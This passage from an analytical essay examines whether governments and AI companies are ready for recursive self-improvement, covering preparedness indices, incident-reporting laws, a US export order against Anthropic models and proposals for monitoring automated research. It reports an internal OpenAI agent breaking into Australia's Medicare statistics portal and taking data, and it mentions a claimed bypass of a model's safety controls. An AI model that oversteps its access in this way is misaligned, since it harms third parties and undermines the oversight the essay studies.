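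The index may have worked mostly as a rough measure of economic development. Advanced economies averaged about 58 points and emerging ones about 47, and the advanced economies also had fewer excess deaths. Shoe size predicts reading ability among schoolchildren in a similar way, because older children have bigger feet and read better. However, splitting 59 countries into two groups makes a real but moderate effect easier to miss, and the sample included few poor countries. Higher scores for early detection and for the risk environment were still clearly associated with fewer deaths in 2021.

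Together, the studies suggest that the index helped somewhat in predicting which countries would do badly, though we could have guessed much of this from their wealth and the general quality of their governments. The index did poorly at predicting which rich country would do best.

### Why the top country did badly

Among the 57 high-income countries that Ledesma and colleagues studied, the United States had the 41st lowest death ratio. Iceland, Australia and New Zealand were among the four lowest.

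Even the highest score in the 2021 edition was only 75.9 out of 100, so ranking first did not mean being ready. The United States also failed to make good use of the capacity it had. Early in the pandemic, official rules prevented the rapid use of diagnostic tests, so the country couldn't tell how far the virus had spread despite having plenty of capable laboratories. States adopted different measures, and mixed messages from officials may have made people less willing to follow those measures.

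New Zealand's leaders coordinated many institutions, approved new measures quickly and explained them well. Being an island also helped, because islands can more easily control who arrives. The other two successful countries were islands too.

It is easier to count laboratories and emergency plans for an index than to predict whether leaders will use them sensibly, which depends partly on prudence and on who is in office. Similarly, a government could build an excellent AI institute with access to every frontier developer and still ignore its findings.

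### Readiness to use AI

Two prominent indices measure how ready countries are for AI. Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, publishes the Government AI Readiness Index, whose 2025 edition covers 195 countries (Cruz, 2025, *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index*). The International Monetary Fund's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)* scores 174 countries as of 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies instead.

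| Index | What it scores | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Government AI Readiness Index, 2025 | 195 countries | Policy capacity, governance, AI infrastructure, public sector adoption, development and diffusion, resilience |
| AI Preparedness Index, 2023 data | 174 countries | Digital infrastructure, human capital and labour market policies, innovation and economic integration, regulation and ethics |
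| AI Safety Index, summer 2026 | 9 companies | Risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, information sharing |

Most of the components in the two country indices measure how easily a country could put AI to work. Credit Libanais, a bank that summarised the Oxford Insights index, says the index aims to find out how far a government can use AI to benefit the public. Computing infrastructure and government offices' use of AI count towards a country's score. The governance component covers whether the government has clear principles for how people should develop and adopt AI, which it can have without the power to stop a training run.

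The World Bank likewise describes the IMF's index as a measure of countries' readiness to adopt and integrate AI. According to IndiaAI's *IMF's new AI Preparedness Index tracks 174 economies including India*, Singapore scored 0.80, Denmark 0.78 and the United States 0.77. These scores are sensible for an index of how well an economy could absorb AI, but they are little evidence of whether Singapore or Denmark, neither of which is home to a frontier developer, could influence one in California.

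The indices also disagree about China, a country that would matter a great deal. Oxford Insights ranked it sixth, while the IMF ranked it 31st. The two indices use data from different years and emphasise different things, so both rankings may be reasonable, and neither can establish whether China is prepared for recursive self-improvement.

### Grading the companies

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the summer 2026 edition of its index, it collected evidence on 37 indicators and asked seven experts to grade nine companies. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Mistral came last despite being based in the EU, which has some of the world's most extensive AI rules, so a country's regulations are a poor substitute for information about its companies.

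These grades are much more relevant to recursive self-improvement than the country scores. One indicator covers how well companies monitor and control their models during internal use. The institute reports that OpenAI's external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". For recursive self-improvement, testing should come before internal use, because the danger could begin during internal research. The experts also noted that xAI had published no data on how well its models could do AI research.

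No company got higher than a D+ for existential safety, the category that covers plans for controlling AI at least as capable as people. Some reviewers accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing towards recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's overall C+ averages its D+ in this category with grades as high as a B+ for information sharing. A company could therefore raise its overall grade by publishing more documents, without gaining more control over its automated research.

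The institute acknowledges other weaknesses. It relies mainly on what companies disclose and can't verify most of their claims, so it struggles to distinguish bad practices from bad disclosure. Each expert decides how much weight to give the indicators within a category. Two indicators also reward companies for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, though a careful company could decline to do either.

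The grades may fairly summarise what informed critics think of these companies, but they are based on judgements about current practice, not on comparison with later accidents.

### What a valid index would have to predict

An index has predictive validity if scores given in advance match what happens later. Researchers could compare countries in the pandemic because Covid killed far more people in some than in others. Catastrophe wouldn't work as the outcome to predict for recursive self-improvement, because scores can't correlate with an outcome that is the same everywhere. If an AI system escaped from an American company and caused a global disaster, Denmark might suffer as much as everyone else however good its institutions were.

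An index would have to predict how well particular institutions perform each of the five functions of capacity, from seeing a problem to correcting mistakes. It needs a separate score for each function and should cover the companies and governments that could affect the outcome, which are far fewer than 195.

Someone would also have to measure the results in a way that doesn't make companies look worse for detecting and reporting more of their incidents. Suppose a careful company has 50 dangerous incidents in a year and detects 80% of them, while a careless one has 100 and detects 10%. If both report everything they find, the careful company reports 40 incidents and the careless one reports 10. The careful company would look four times as dangerous despite having half as many incidents. Similarly, countries that counted their Covid deaths properly looked worse than those that didn't.

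Companies also differ in how much risk they take on. One that runs a million AI agents will have more incidents than one that runs a thousand, so a fair comparison needs a correction like the one for age, such as counting incidents per hour of agent work. Even this would be rough, because an hour of training a new model is more dangerous than an hour of fixing a website.

An index should also predict outcomes better than simple facts do. The preparedness scores did not clearly predict Covid-19 outcomes better than national wealth did. An AI index that mostly ranked companies by size or by how much they publish would add little to what we already know.

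Written promises are easy for an index to check, but it would be better to look at what a company or government did when caution required significant sacrifices. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. An index that had given them full credit for those pledges would have measured intentions that didn't last.

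The hardest problem is that there are so few companies to compare. Across 183 countries, a correlation stronger than about 0.15 passes the usual test of statistical significance, but across nine companies it has to be stronger than about 0.67. The best predictor that Ledesma and colleagues found, government effectiveness, had a correlation of 0.60 in absolute value, so an index of AI companies could predict outcomes equally well and still fail the test.

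Researchers could get more data by scoring decisions instead of companies. They might record how a developer responded to each warning from its own monitors, or how officials performed in an exercise, and check whether an earlier score had predicted the result. Because the same few people may make most of a company's decisions, a hundred decisions from one company provide less evidence than a hundred from different companies. A company that handles small warnings well might still ignore one that threatened its most valuable project.

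## Testing today's institutions by exercise, incident and legal power

Nobody has built such an index, so the evidence for premise 4, that institutions now fall below the standard they need to meet, has to come from rougher tests. Officials have rehearsed emergencies, an AI agent has broken into a government website, and the US government has ordered a company to cut off access to its best models. These events provide more evidence about some functions of capacity than about others.

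### Rehearsing a disaster

In October 2016 the British government ran Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of the seventh week of a flu pandemic, with about 950 participants. In the scenario, up to half the population caught the virus and at least 200,000 people died. The official report concluded that Britain's preparations were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic" and made 22 recommendations. One concern was that social care could not look after all the patients hospitals would discharge to make room.

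Covid arrived a little over three years later. By June 2020 the government had completed fewer than half of the recommendations, partly because it had moved staff to planning for a no-deal Brexit. It kept the write-up secret until October 2020, so for most of that time outsiders couldn't press it to act. Cygnus exposed the problem, but the government failed to correct it. An index that rewards countries for practising their emergency plans would still have counted the exercise in Britain's favour.

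Cygnus let its players practise coping with a pandemic but not stopping one, because the scenario started in the seventh week, when the virus was already everywhere. An AI exercise that began after a dangerous system had escaped would have the same flaw, since the most important decisions might come months earlier, inside a company.

Chan and colleagues want governments to run war games that simulate an intelligence explosion. They cite existing games, including one from RAND, an American research organisation, about a surprise in cyber operations, and another called Intelligence Rising. In Intelligence Rising, players act as governments and AI companies and decide how hard to race and whether to cooperate. After 43 games over four years, the organisers reported that racing tended to be destabilising. Players repeatedly reached international agreements but had trouble maintaining them.

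The game's result sounds plausible, but it is weak evidence about real governments. The organisers decide how fast AI improves in the game, so a bad ending may only reflect what they already expected. The players also know that nobody will go bankrupt or lose an election in real life.

A successful exercise proves less than a failed one. Suppose a government rehearses an emergency procedure ten times and it works every time. If the procedure really failed 26% of the time, the chance of ten successes in a row would be 0.74^10, or about 5%, so a perfect record over ten exercises can't confidently rule out a failure rate of one in four. But a single failed exercise can expose a missing plan, as Exercise Cygnus exposed problems in social care.

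### What companies have to report

A government can't respond to an acceleration it doesn't know about. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, is one of the few laws that deal directly with AI used inside companies. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that covers the risks of internal use, and to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use, normally every three months. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in immediate danger.

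New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, shortens the usual deadline for incident reports to 72 hours. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also asks companies to report serious incidents, but signing it is voluntary. The code helps companies comply with the AI Act, which mainly covers models that companies put on the market. How far the Act applies to models that developers never release is disputed.

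So internal use isn't entirely hidden, at least in California. But the reporting SB 53 requires is about catastrophic risk, and a company that sincerely considers the risk low could obey the law without revealing that its research had become three times as fast. Chan and colleagues describe this kind of gap when they object that current rules don't specify which indicators companies must report.

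They would like companies to report three kinds of information. The first would help officials estimate how likely an intelligence explosion is, and includes how a developer divides its research spending between people, computing power for experiments and computing power to run AI researchers. The second would help officials notice that an explosion had started, and includes the share of research contributions that come from AI. The third concerns oversight, and includes how a company decides to let more of its staff or systems use a new model internally.

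In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 indicators. They recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, and they name four promising candidates for it.

| Indicator | What a rise or shift might mean | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| AI's role in high-stakes research decisions | AI is helping to choose what to train or release | Staff may understate how much they rely on it |
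| Incidents in which AI subverts research | The company needs more oversight | Companies that look harder will find more |
| How a company divides its computing power | More of it is going to AI that works inside the company | Companies may classify the same work differently |
| Computing costs as a share of research spending | Machines are replacing people | The share also rises when chips get more expensive |

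None of these would settle much on its own. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* recommends reading them together, since a growing role for AI in important decisions is more worrying if the AI's work also contains more defects.

The most useful idea in the paper may be the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. If AI systems at a company write 1,000 code changes a week that need checking and staff check 400 of them, the gap is 600. If the AI systems then double their output and staff still check 400, the gap grows to 1,600. The company could therefore truthfully report that it was doing as much oversight as ever while more of its research went unchecked.

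Companies may refuse to share sensitive figures unless the government combines them into an industry-wide total, but a total can obscure a sharp change at one company. If research at one of five companies became three times as fast and the others stayed the same, the average speed would rise by only 40%. A regulator looking for the start of an intelligence explosion would need figures for each company.

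The paper describes the number of researchers, the division of computing power and the share of spending on computers as relatively straightforward for companies to track. This counts slightly against premise 5, that the gap between institutions and the standard they need to meet won't close in time, because a legislature could require these figures without waiting for new science. Incidents are harder to track because nobody has settled what counts as one.

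### How long the Medicare breach took to reach the top

An incident in Australia shows with unusual precision how slowly such information can travel. In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and took public and non-public data. In November the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about its response, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the timeline.

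| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI's security team had recorded it | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 |
| From that record until OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 |
| From the email until the prime minister's office knew | 10 to 19 September | 9 |
| Total | 19 June to 19 September | 92 |

About nine tenths of the delay came before the Australian government had heard anything. Press reports often give this part as 84 days because they count from 18 June, the date of the breach in the United States. METR reported in November that the time horizon of AI models was doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would have grown about 1.8-fold in those 92 days.

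Noticing the breach took longest. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI found it while reviewing old training and evaluation records after the Hugging Face incident in July. Information Age reports that this review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Without the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI might have found the breach much later or not at all.

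OpenAI then waited about a month because it wanted to give the Australians a complete account. It now accepts that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. An early report might have been wrong, but the portal remained vulnerable while OpenAI waited. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the disclosure took "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

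The Australian government was also fairly slow. OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42 on a Thursday morning, in an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff checked the inbox once a day and saw the message on Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours later. Technicians confirmed the problem the following Tuesday. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's own AI Safety Institute learned of it four days later. Bot Mutiny adds that Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, twelve days after OpenAI had offered a briefing.

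The email didn't describe an emergency. OpenAI had found no evidence that its agent had seen patients' records, deleted anything or kept its access. A public inbox presumably also attracts plenty of false reports, so it was sensible for the officials to check before alarming the prime minister. The same staff might have acted within hours if the agent had shut down hospital payments. But they lacked a direct line to the company. Richard Marles, who was acting prime minister at the time, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September, and said that Altman did not mention the breach.

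A legal reporting deadline would have removed only part of the delay. If OpenAI had reported the breach within 72 hours of 12 August, Australia would have heard after 66 days instead of 92. A deadline could not have shortened the 54 days before the company noticed the breach. California's SB 53 might not have applied anyway, because it defines critical safety incidents mostly in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk. A report under that law would also have gone to California, not the Australian government.

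The 92 days also understate the response time, which runs until a measure stops the same thing from happening again. They cover only the time the news took to reach people with the power to make a national decision.

### Who could stop a training run?

If a government learned that a company's research was getting out of control, it would need the power to stop the work. No American law was written to let an agency halt a training run. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation of SB 53, which a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars might regard as a minor expense. The European Commission can make a company restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model from the European market, but this hardly threatens a company that is training a model in Texas and has no plans to sell it yet.

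A company's own leaders can stop a run at any time. To do the same, the US government would probably have to stretch a law meant for something else or persuade Congress to pass a new one. The Chinese government faces fewer legal obstacles but might find it no easier to tell what a company was doing.

Even some of the legislators who wrote American AI safety laws don't think those laws are enough. On 3 September 2026 five state legislators, the lead sponsors of such laws in California, New York and Illinois, published *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). They still wanted governments to act, but they also asked AI companies to negotiate limits on the pace of development themselves, with outside verification, because AI's advances were "likely to exceed the current speed of government action".

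### The order to Anthropic

By then the federal government had shown that it could act quickly. Anthropic launched Fable 5, its most powerful public model, on 9 June 2026. The next day, someone claimed on the social network X to have defeated the model's safety controls. At 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend all access by foreign nationals to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners in the United States and on Anthropic's staff.

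Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that night because it could not reliably tell its users' nationalities (Tech Policy Press). *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the order as apparently the first export control aimed at particular AI models instead of chips. The government lifted it on 30 June, 18 days later (Xinhua, *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models*, 2026).

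The binding order came two days after a public sign of trouble, and full compliance followed a few hours later. No other case in the last three sections was nearly as fast. This case is evidence against the view that governments are always too slow for AI.

It is less clear whether the order was lawful. Just Security, a website about national security law, noted that the government had not published the order, the reason for it or its legal basis. The most likely basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets Commerce privately tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular activity. Commerce has often used this power to restrict sales of chip technology to China.

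But using a chatbot isn't obviously an export. American rules can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even if it happens within the United States. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog points out that the letter targeted the models themselves and did not identify any controlled output. A user has at most potential access to answers a model hasn't yet written, and Commerce's export bureau has said that potential access doesn't count as release. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export law unprecedented. Rozenshtein thought the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear, which seems about right for a judgement made three days after the order.

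It is even harder to judge whether the order was prudent. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, a blog post by the law firm Centre Law Group, makes the case well that it was. If officials believed that foreigners could use the model for cyberattacks, the cautious course was to stop access first and argue about the technical details afterwards. The suspension could also be reversed, while a serious attack might have done permanent damage.

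Anthropic answered that the flaw was narrow and that other companies' models could already do what it unlocked. Under the earlier test for when preparation is worthwhile, p × d × L > C, this is mainly an argument about d, the fraction of the loss that a measure prevents. If attackers could switch to a competitor's model, d was close to zero, and the order cut off a product with hundreds of millions of users while preventing almost none of the loss. The government presumably disagreed, but outsiders can't tell who was right without seeing its evidence.

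They can't rule out worse motives either. *Is Trump using national security as excuse to punish Anthropic?* (Combs, 2026) raises one in its title. But the government also had reasons to stay on good terms with the company. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) mentions a report that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers inside the National Security Agency to help with offensive cyber operations. A published explanation would have made it easier to tell a security decision from a political one. The details of the flaw may have had to stay secret, but it is hard to see why the legal basis did.

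The order was the wrong way to control recursive self-improvement, because it restricted who could use two finished models and did not stop Anthropic from training the next one. Barring foreign staff from using the models might have slowed the company's research, but American staff could apparently carry on.

The order also did not test enforcement against a company that resisted, because Anthropic complied at once. Anyone could check that it had, because the public service stopped working. If the government had ordered it to stop using a model for internal research, outsiders could not have seen whether it complied. A less cooperative company could have continued the research in a data centre and said it had stopped.

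### Twenty countries without the two largest powers

On 21 September 2026, leaders and foreign ministers called for tighter control of the most capable AI models. Their statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), has 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. They include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports 21 countries, perhaps because Finland's president and prime minister both signed.

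The leaders asked companies for transparent safety protocols, with compulsory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments for common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, help with verification and bring states together when AI crossed certain capability thresholds.

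The last request comes closest to what an intelligence explosion would require, but is also the most tentative. The call is not binding, and, as Stanciuc points out, the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign it. Anthropic and OpenAI are American, and their main foreign competitors are Chinese, so the signatories did not include the governments with the most direct power over frontier developers. Britain may still play a larger part, since its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the same week that he wanted to broker a global agreement during its G20 presidency.

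The signatories have some influence. The European Commission can set conditions for selling models in one of the world's richest markets. That gives it more power over products than over research, which a company can continue without European customers.

Testing before deployment may also come too late. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) notes that the agent in the Medicare breach ran on a model meant only for internal use, without the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. A rule requiring tests only before public release would not have applied to that model. The leaders could avoid this by defining deployment to include internal use, but their text leaves this open.

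Albanese signed the call, which came out two days after his office learned of the Medicare breach and two days before he told the public about the breach at the United Nations. Keeping quiet for a few days while technicians secure a website is reasonable. But the delay shows why shared incident reporting is harder than it sounds, since even a government that supports it may want time to prepare before telling anyone.

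Goldstein doubts that any broader agreement on slowing AI is close. He argues that a pause would be out of reach without China and impossible to enforce without some control over the supply of AI chips. He notes that Anthropic's analysis of how to slow down never mentions China. Anthropic does acknowledge that earlier systems for verifying arms agreements took decades to build. The chip supply is one of the more hopeful parts of the problem because so few companies make advanced chips, but governments would still have to agree on how to use that advantage.

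Most countries could be well prepared and still have no say in the outcome. The shortfall is therefore easiest to see in coordination, even without knowing exactly what standard institutions need to meet. But the refusal to sign one declaration doesn't prove that the United States or China would refuse to cooperate in an emergency. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on little before the Cuban Missile Crisis, and the first serious limits on nuclear testing came after it.

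### Did anything change afterwards?

An institution can make up for a slow response if it learns enough from it. OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), which outlined stronger safeguards and offered help with the country's cyber defences. On 6 October, 55 days after OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney that the company had introduced new measures to prevent a repeat (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*).

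It is too early to say whether the measures work. When a company says it has fixed something, outsiders should test that claim, preferably by checking how often its new monitoring catches an agent that someone has instructed to misbehave. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes a test of this kind, with the result given as the percentage of attempts caught. However, this test would not measure how often agents behave badly when left alone.

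The Australian government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review by its agencies. Information Age reports that the government plans to introduce a dedicated AI safety law in 2027. Even a bill introduced on 1 January would come more than six months after the breach, and Parliament would still have to pass it. The law could cover Australian victims, but the next agent to escape will probably belong to a company in another country. Quicker changes are possible, such as a phone number that AI companies can call at any hour to reach someone with authority.

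The Commerce Department lifted the American order to Anthropic after reviewing the national security concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). This correction took 18 days, which is quick compared with the 30 months NIH took to revise its guidelines on recombinant DNA. But if a government doesn't explain what was wrong or how it was fixed, other developers can't learn how to avoid the same order, and officials considering another one have little to guide them.

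British ministers knew what Cygnus had found but let other work displace most of the fixes. This is probably the most common reason that known problems go unfixed. After the Medicare breach, public anger and a parliamentary inquiry are keeping Australian politicians interested, but both will fade if nothing else happens for a year or two.

### A scorecard

These cases support premise 4 most strongly for seeing and coordinating. Governments don't get the figures they need to recognise an acceleration, and the two most important countries haven't agreed on limits. The premise looks weaker for deciding, since the US government needed only two days to decide in June, though speed helps little if the decision is bad. The evidence for the rest is thin and comes from a handful of events, most of which became public because something went wrong.

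| Function or quality | Known | Disputed | Unmeasured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing | News of the Medicare breach took 92 days to reach the Australian prime minister's office | How far EU rules cover models that companies use only internally | How fast research is accelerating at most frontier developers |
| Deciding | The US government issued an order two days after a public claim that Fable 5 was unsafe | Whether export law allowed the order | How long a decision to halt a training run would take |
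| Enforcing | Anthropic complied within hours | Whether the order had to be so broad | Whether a government could stop a company that hid its research |
| Coordinating | The United States and China did not sign the leaders' call | Whether countries could verify a slowdown | Whether rival governments would cooperate in an emergency |
| Correcting | Britain left most of the Cygnus recommendations unfinished, and Australia plans an AI safety law for 2027 | Whether lifting the order to Anthropic corrected a mistake or ended a useful precaution | Whether OpenAI's new safeguards work |
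| Prudence | The US government did not publish its reasons when it issued the order | Whether the order was a sensible precaution | Whether leaders would give up a large advantage to avoid a catastrophe |

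## Preparing, improvising, relying on AI or slowing down

The preparedness argument's fifth premise is that the gap between institutions and the standard they need to meet will not close by itself in time. This premise would be false if governments could improvise well enough once a crisis arrived, or if capable AI made them much better at understanding what is happening and deciding what to do. If neither is enough, someone has to act beforehand, by preparing institutions for very fast progress or by slowing that progress.

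### What Congress did in eight days

In March 2020 the US Congress took little more than a week to pass the CARES Act, which was worth about $2 trillion and was one of the largest spending laws in its history. The World Health Organization had called Covid-19 a pandemic on 11 March. Senate Republicans introduced a first version of the bill on 19 March, the Senate passed a much-changed version by 96 votes to 0 on 25 March, and President Trump signed it on 27 March. By contrast, the EU's AI Act took more than three years to get from proposal to law.

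The first payments of up to $1,200 reached people's bank accounts about two weeks later. The tax authority could send them quickly because it already held most people's income records and many people's bank details, and it had made similar payments in 2008. Unemployment benefits went less smoothly. Many states' computer systems were too old to work out a share of each worker's lost wages, so Congress gave every recipient the same extra $600 a week. Congress's auditor later estimated that $100 billion to $135 billion of the unemployment benefits paid during the pandemic went to fraud.

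A legislature can decide very fast when nearly everyone agrees there is an emergency, but the results depend on what its agencies can already do. Congress was reacting to full hospitals, closed shops and a collapsing stock market. Most voters would not see an acceleration inside an AI company, and it might even push share prices up.

### What Operation Warp Speed already had

The US government announced Operation Warp Speed, a programme to develop, manufacture and distribute Covid vaccines, on 15 May 2020. The Food and Drug Administration authorised the first vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, on 11 December, less than seven months later. The previous record for developing a new vaccine was about four years, for mumps. The programme's best idea was to pay for large-scale manufacturing before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. This risked wasting money on a vaccine that failed so that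 doses of one that worked would be ready months earlier.

The first vaccines used mRNA, genetic instructions that make the body's cells produce a harmless piece of the virus. Most of what the vaccines needed existed before the pandemic.

| What the programme needed | When it became available |
|---|---|
| Legal power to authorise an unlicensed vaccine in an emergency | 2004 |
| A way to stop injected mRNA from causing severe inflammation | 2005 |
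| A federal agency that pays for emergency vaccines and drugs | 2006 |
| A way to hold a coronavirus's spike protein in the right shape | 2017 |
| The genetic sequence of the new virus | January 2020 |
| Billions of dollars in new funding | March 2020 |
| Contracts to make doses before the trials ended | From spring 2020 |

Moderna gave a volunteer the first dose of its vaccine on 16 March 2020, two months before the government announced the programme. Pfizer paid to develop its own vaccine, although a $1.95 billion government order in July guaranteed it a customer. The programme did worst at vaccinating people, the part officials had prepared for least. They had talked of vaccinating 20 million Americans by the end of the year, but about three million had received a first dose by then.

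AI has no good counterpart to the first four rows of the table. No American agency has a power designed to halt a training run, and nobody has a tested way to verify that a run in another country has stopped. Congress could find the money for verification research in a week, but the research would still take years.

Seven months might also be too long. At the rate METR reported in November, AI's time horizon would grow almost fourfold in that time. If research ran at ten times today's pace, seven months would bring nearly six years of progress. Nearly 300,000 Americans had died of Covid by the day the first vaccine was authorised. A country can recover from losses on that scale and prepare better for the next pandemic, but it might not recover from some AI failures.

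### The case for reacting

Dean Ball, who was the main staff writer on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and had joined OpenAI by July 2026, defends waiting on principle. In an interview with Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, he said that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive", because the people are supposed to have an impulse and the government then responds to it. He also said he worried about locking society into a bad arrangement and so bringing about the future people wanted to avoid.

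This is a good argument against detailed rules for AI systems that nobody has built yet. But it assumes that the public will notice the problem while there is still time to respond. Laws written in a panic can also be bad. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, think public pressure might lead politicians to pass ill-considered or draconian laws if automated research became clearly dangerous. Their example is a recent proposal to ban AI data centres, which would slow AI research but also remove computing power that could help the economy and other sciences.

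Ball doesn't want governments to invent new bodies in a hurry either. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, published in Hyperdimensional in February 2026, he wrote that adapting existing kinds of institution was wiser than "back-of-the-envelope improvisation of new institutions". So even a strong defender of reactive government wants some of the institutions in place before governments have to react.

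### Asking AI for help

AI might help governments react better. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes AI systems that check claims in real time, forecast the effects of policies and tutor politicians on unfamiliar subjects. Some of this already works. In one experiment, short conversations with GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months. Expert human forecasters still beat the best AI models when the paper was written in 2025, but the models have since roughly caught up.

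AI might help most with negotiation. The Baruch Plan failed partly because inspectors would have seen far more of the Soviet Union than its leaders could tolerate. An AI system, unlike a human inspector, can be made to forget what it has seen. Two governments could give AI delegates their secrets, let them work out an agreement and then have them delete everything except the terms. An AI inspector might similarly visit a data centre and report only whether it complies with a treaty. Each government would have to be sure that the other had not tampered with the system, but that may be easier than opening a whole country to inspection.

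If help like this arrived before the hard choices had to be made, premise 5 would probably be false. MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons to think it will come too late for some of those choices. AI that can flood public debate with persuasive falsehoods may arrive before AI that can help govern it, and a small group might seize power with AI that is well short of superintelligent.

The best chance to influence some other problems comes well before they arrive. Governments are now setting norms for autonomous weapons, and those norms could affect how many drones they build later. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027. Countries might live with these norms and agreements for decades.

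Some delays also don't shrink when thinking gets faster. Treaties can take years to negotiate, and officials need time to learn enough about a subject to judge advice on it. Elections happen on fixed dates. A US senator elected in November 2026 will normally serve until January 2033, so voters may already have chosen some of the people who will deal with an intelligence explosion.

The remaining reason is that people agree on fair terms more easily behind a "veil of ignorance", before they know who will come out ahead. Nearly all Americans might now agree that no small group should be able to take complete control of the government. Once it becomes clear whom AI is making powerful, those people will have a motive to resist such a rule and more power to do so.

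The time lags are the most convincing of these reasons, because nearly every law and treaty has them. The veil of ignorance is a weaker reason, since everyone already knows which two countries and which few companies are ahead. Still, one good reason is enough to make waiting risky for the choices it applies to.

### Why governments might not use it

AI can help only the institutions that use it. In *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025), which Chan and colleagues cite, Lizka Vaintrob argues that the US government is adopting AI more slowly than private companies, and that a growing gap could leave it unable to respond to the problems AI creates. Vaintrob also warns that a government that has fallen behind might rush AI into use during a crisis without proper checks.

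Ball told Wiblin that data privacy rules and freedom-of-information laws are among the obstacles to government use of AI. Civil servants may hesitate to ask a chatbot a frank question if the public could later request a copy. Procurement also takes time. If a ministry took two years to approve a model, and time horizons kept doubling at the current rate measured by METR, the approved model's time horizon would be about a hundredth as long as the newest model's.

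Governments can fix much of this. MacAskill and Moorhouse want them to change the rules on sensitive work, sign confidentiality agreements with the main developers and start training staff. But a regulator that used AI to judge an AI company would probably rely on that company's model or a rival's. Chan and colleagues add that nobody yet knows how to use AI reliably to oversee other AI, the task a regulator would most need help with.

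### Plans that wait for a trigger

Chan and colleagues suggest several measures that governments could prepare now and activate later. Outside evaluators could test AI systems before a company uses them internally. Auditors could work inside AI companies, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at power stations. Governments could also write emergency plans for mass unemployment, an international crisis or a loss of control over AI.

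They also propose working out with data centre operators how to pause particular research workloads. An operator could then stop a company's automated research but leave its chatbots running for hospitals and schools, which is roughly the opposite of what the US government's June order to Anthropic did.

Each of these plans needs someone to decide when to use it. If automation increases in small steps, people could argue for months about whether an intelligence explosion has begun. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing on a trigger point in advance, such as AI doing 50% of the work of machine learning researchers. The share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI does with only high-level human supervision is a different measure and covers only one company. If that share kept rising by five percentage points a month, as it did on average between March and August, it would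 pass 50% in January 2027, and nobody has agreed on what should happen then.

A single trigger is also easy to misread or manipulate. Suppose an indicator has an 80% chance of detecting a real explosion and a 10% chance of raising a false alarm. If governments used three such indicators and acted when at least two were positive, the chance of detection would be

3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.8³ ≈ 0.90,

and the chance of a false alarm would be

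3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ ≈ 0.03.

Both would improve, but only if the indicators were independent, and three figures from one company's accounts would not be.

### Who would check the companies?

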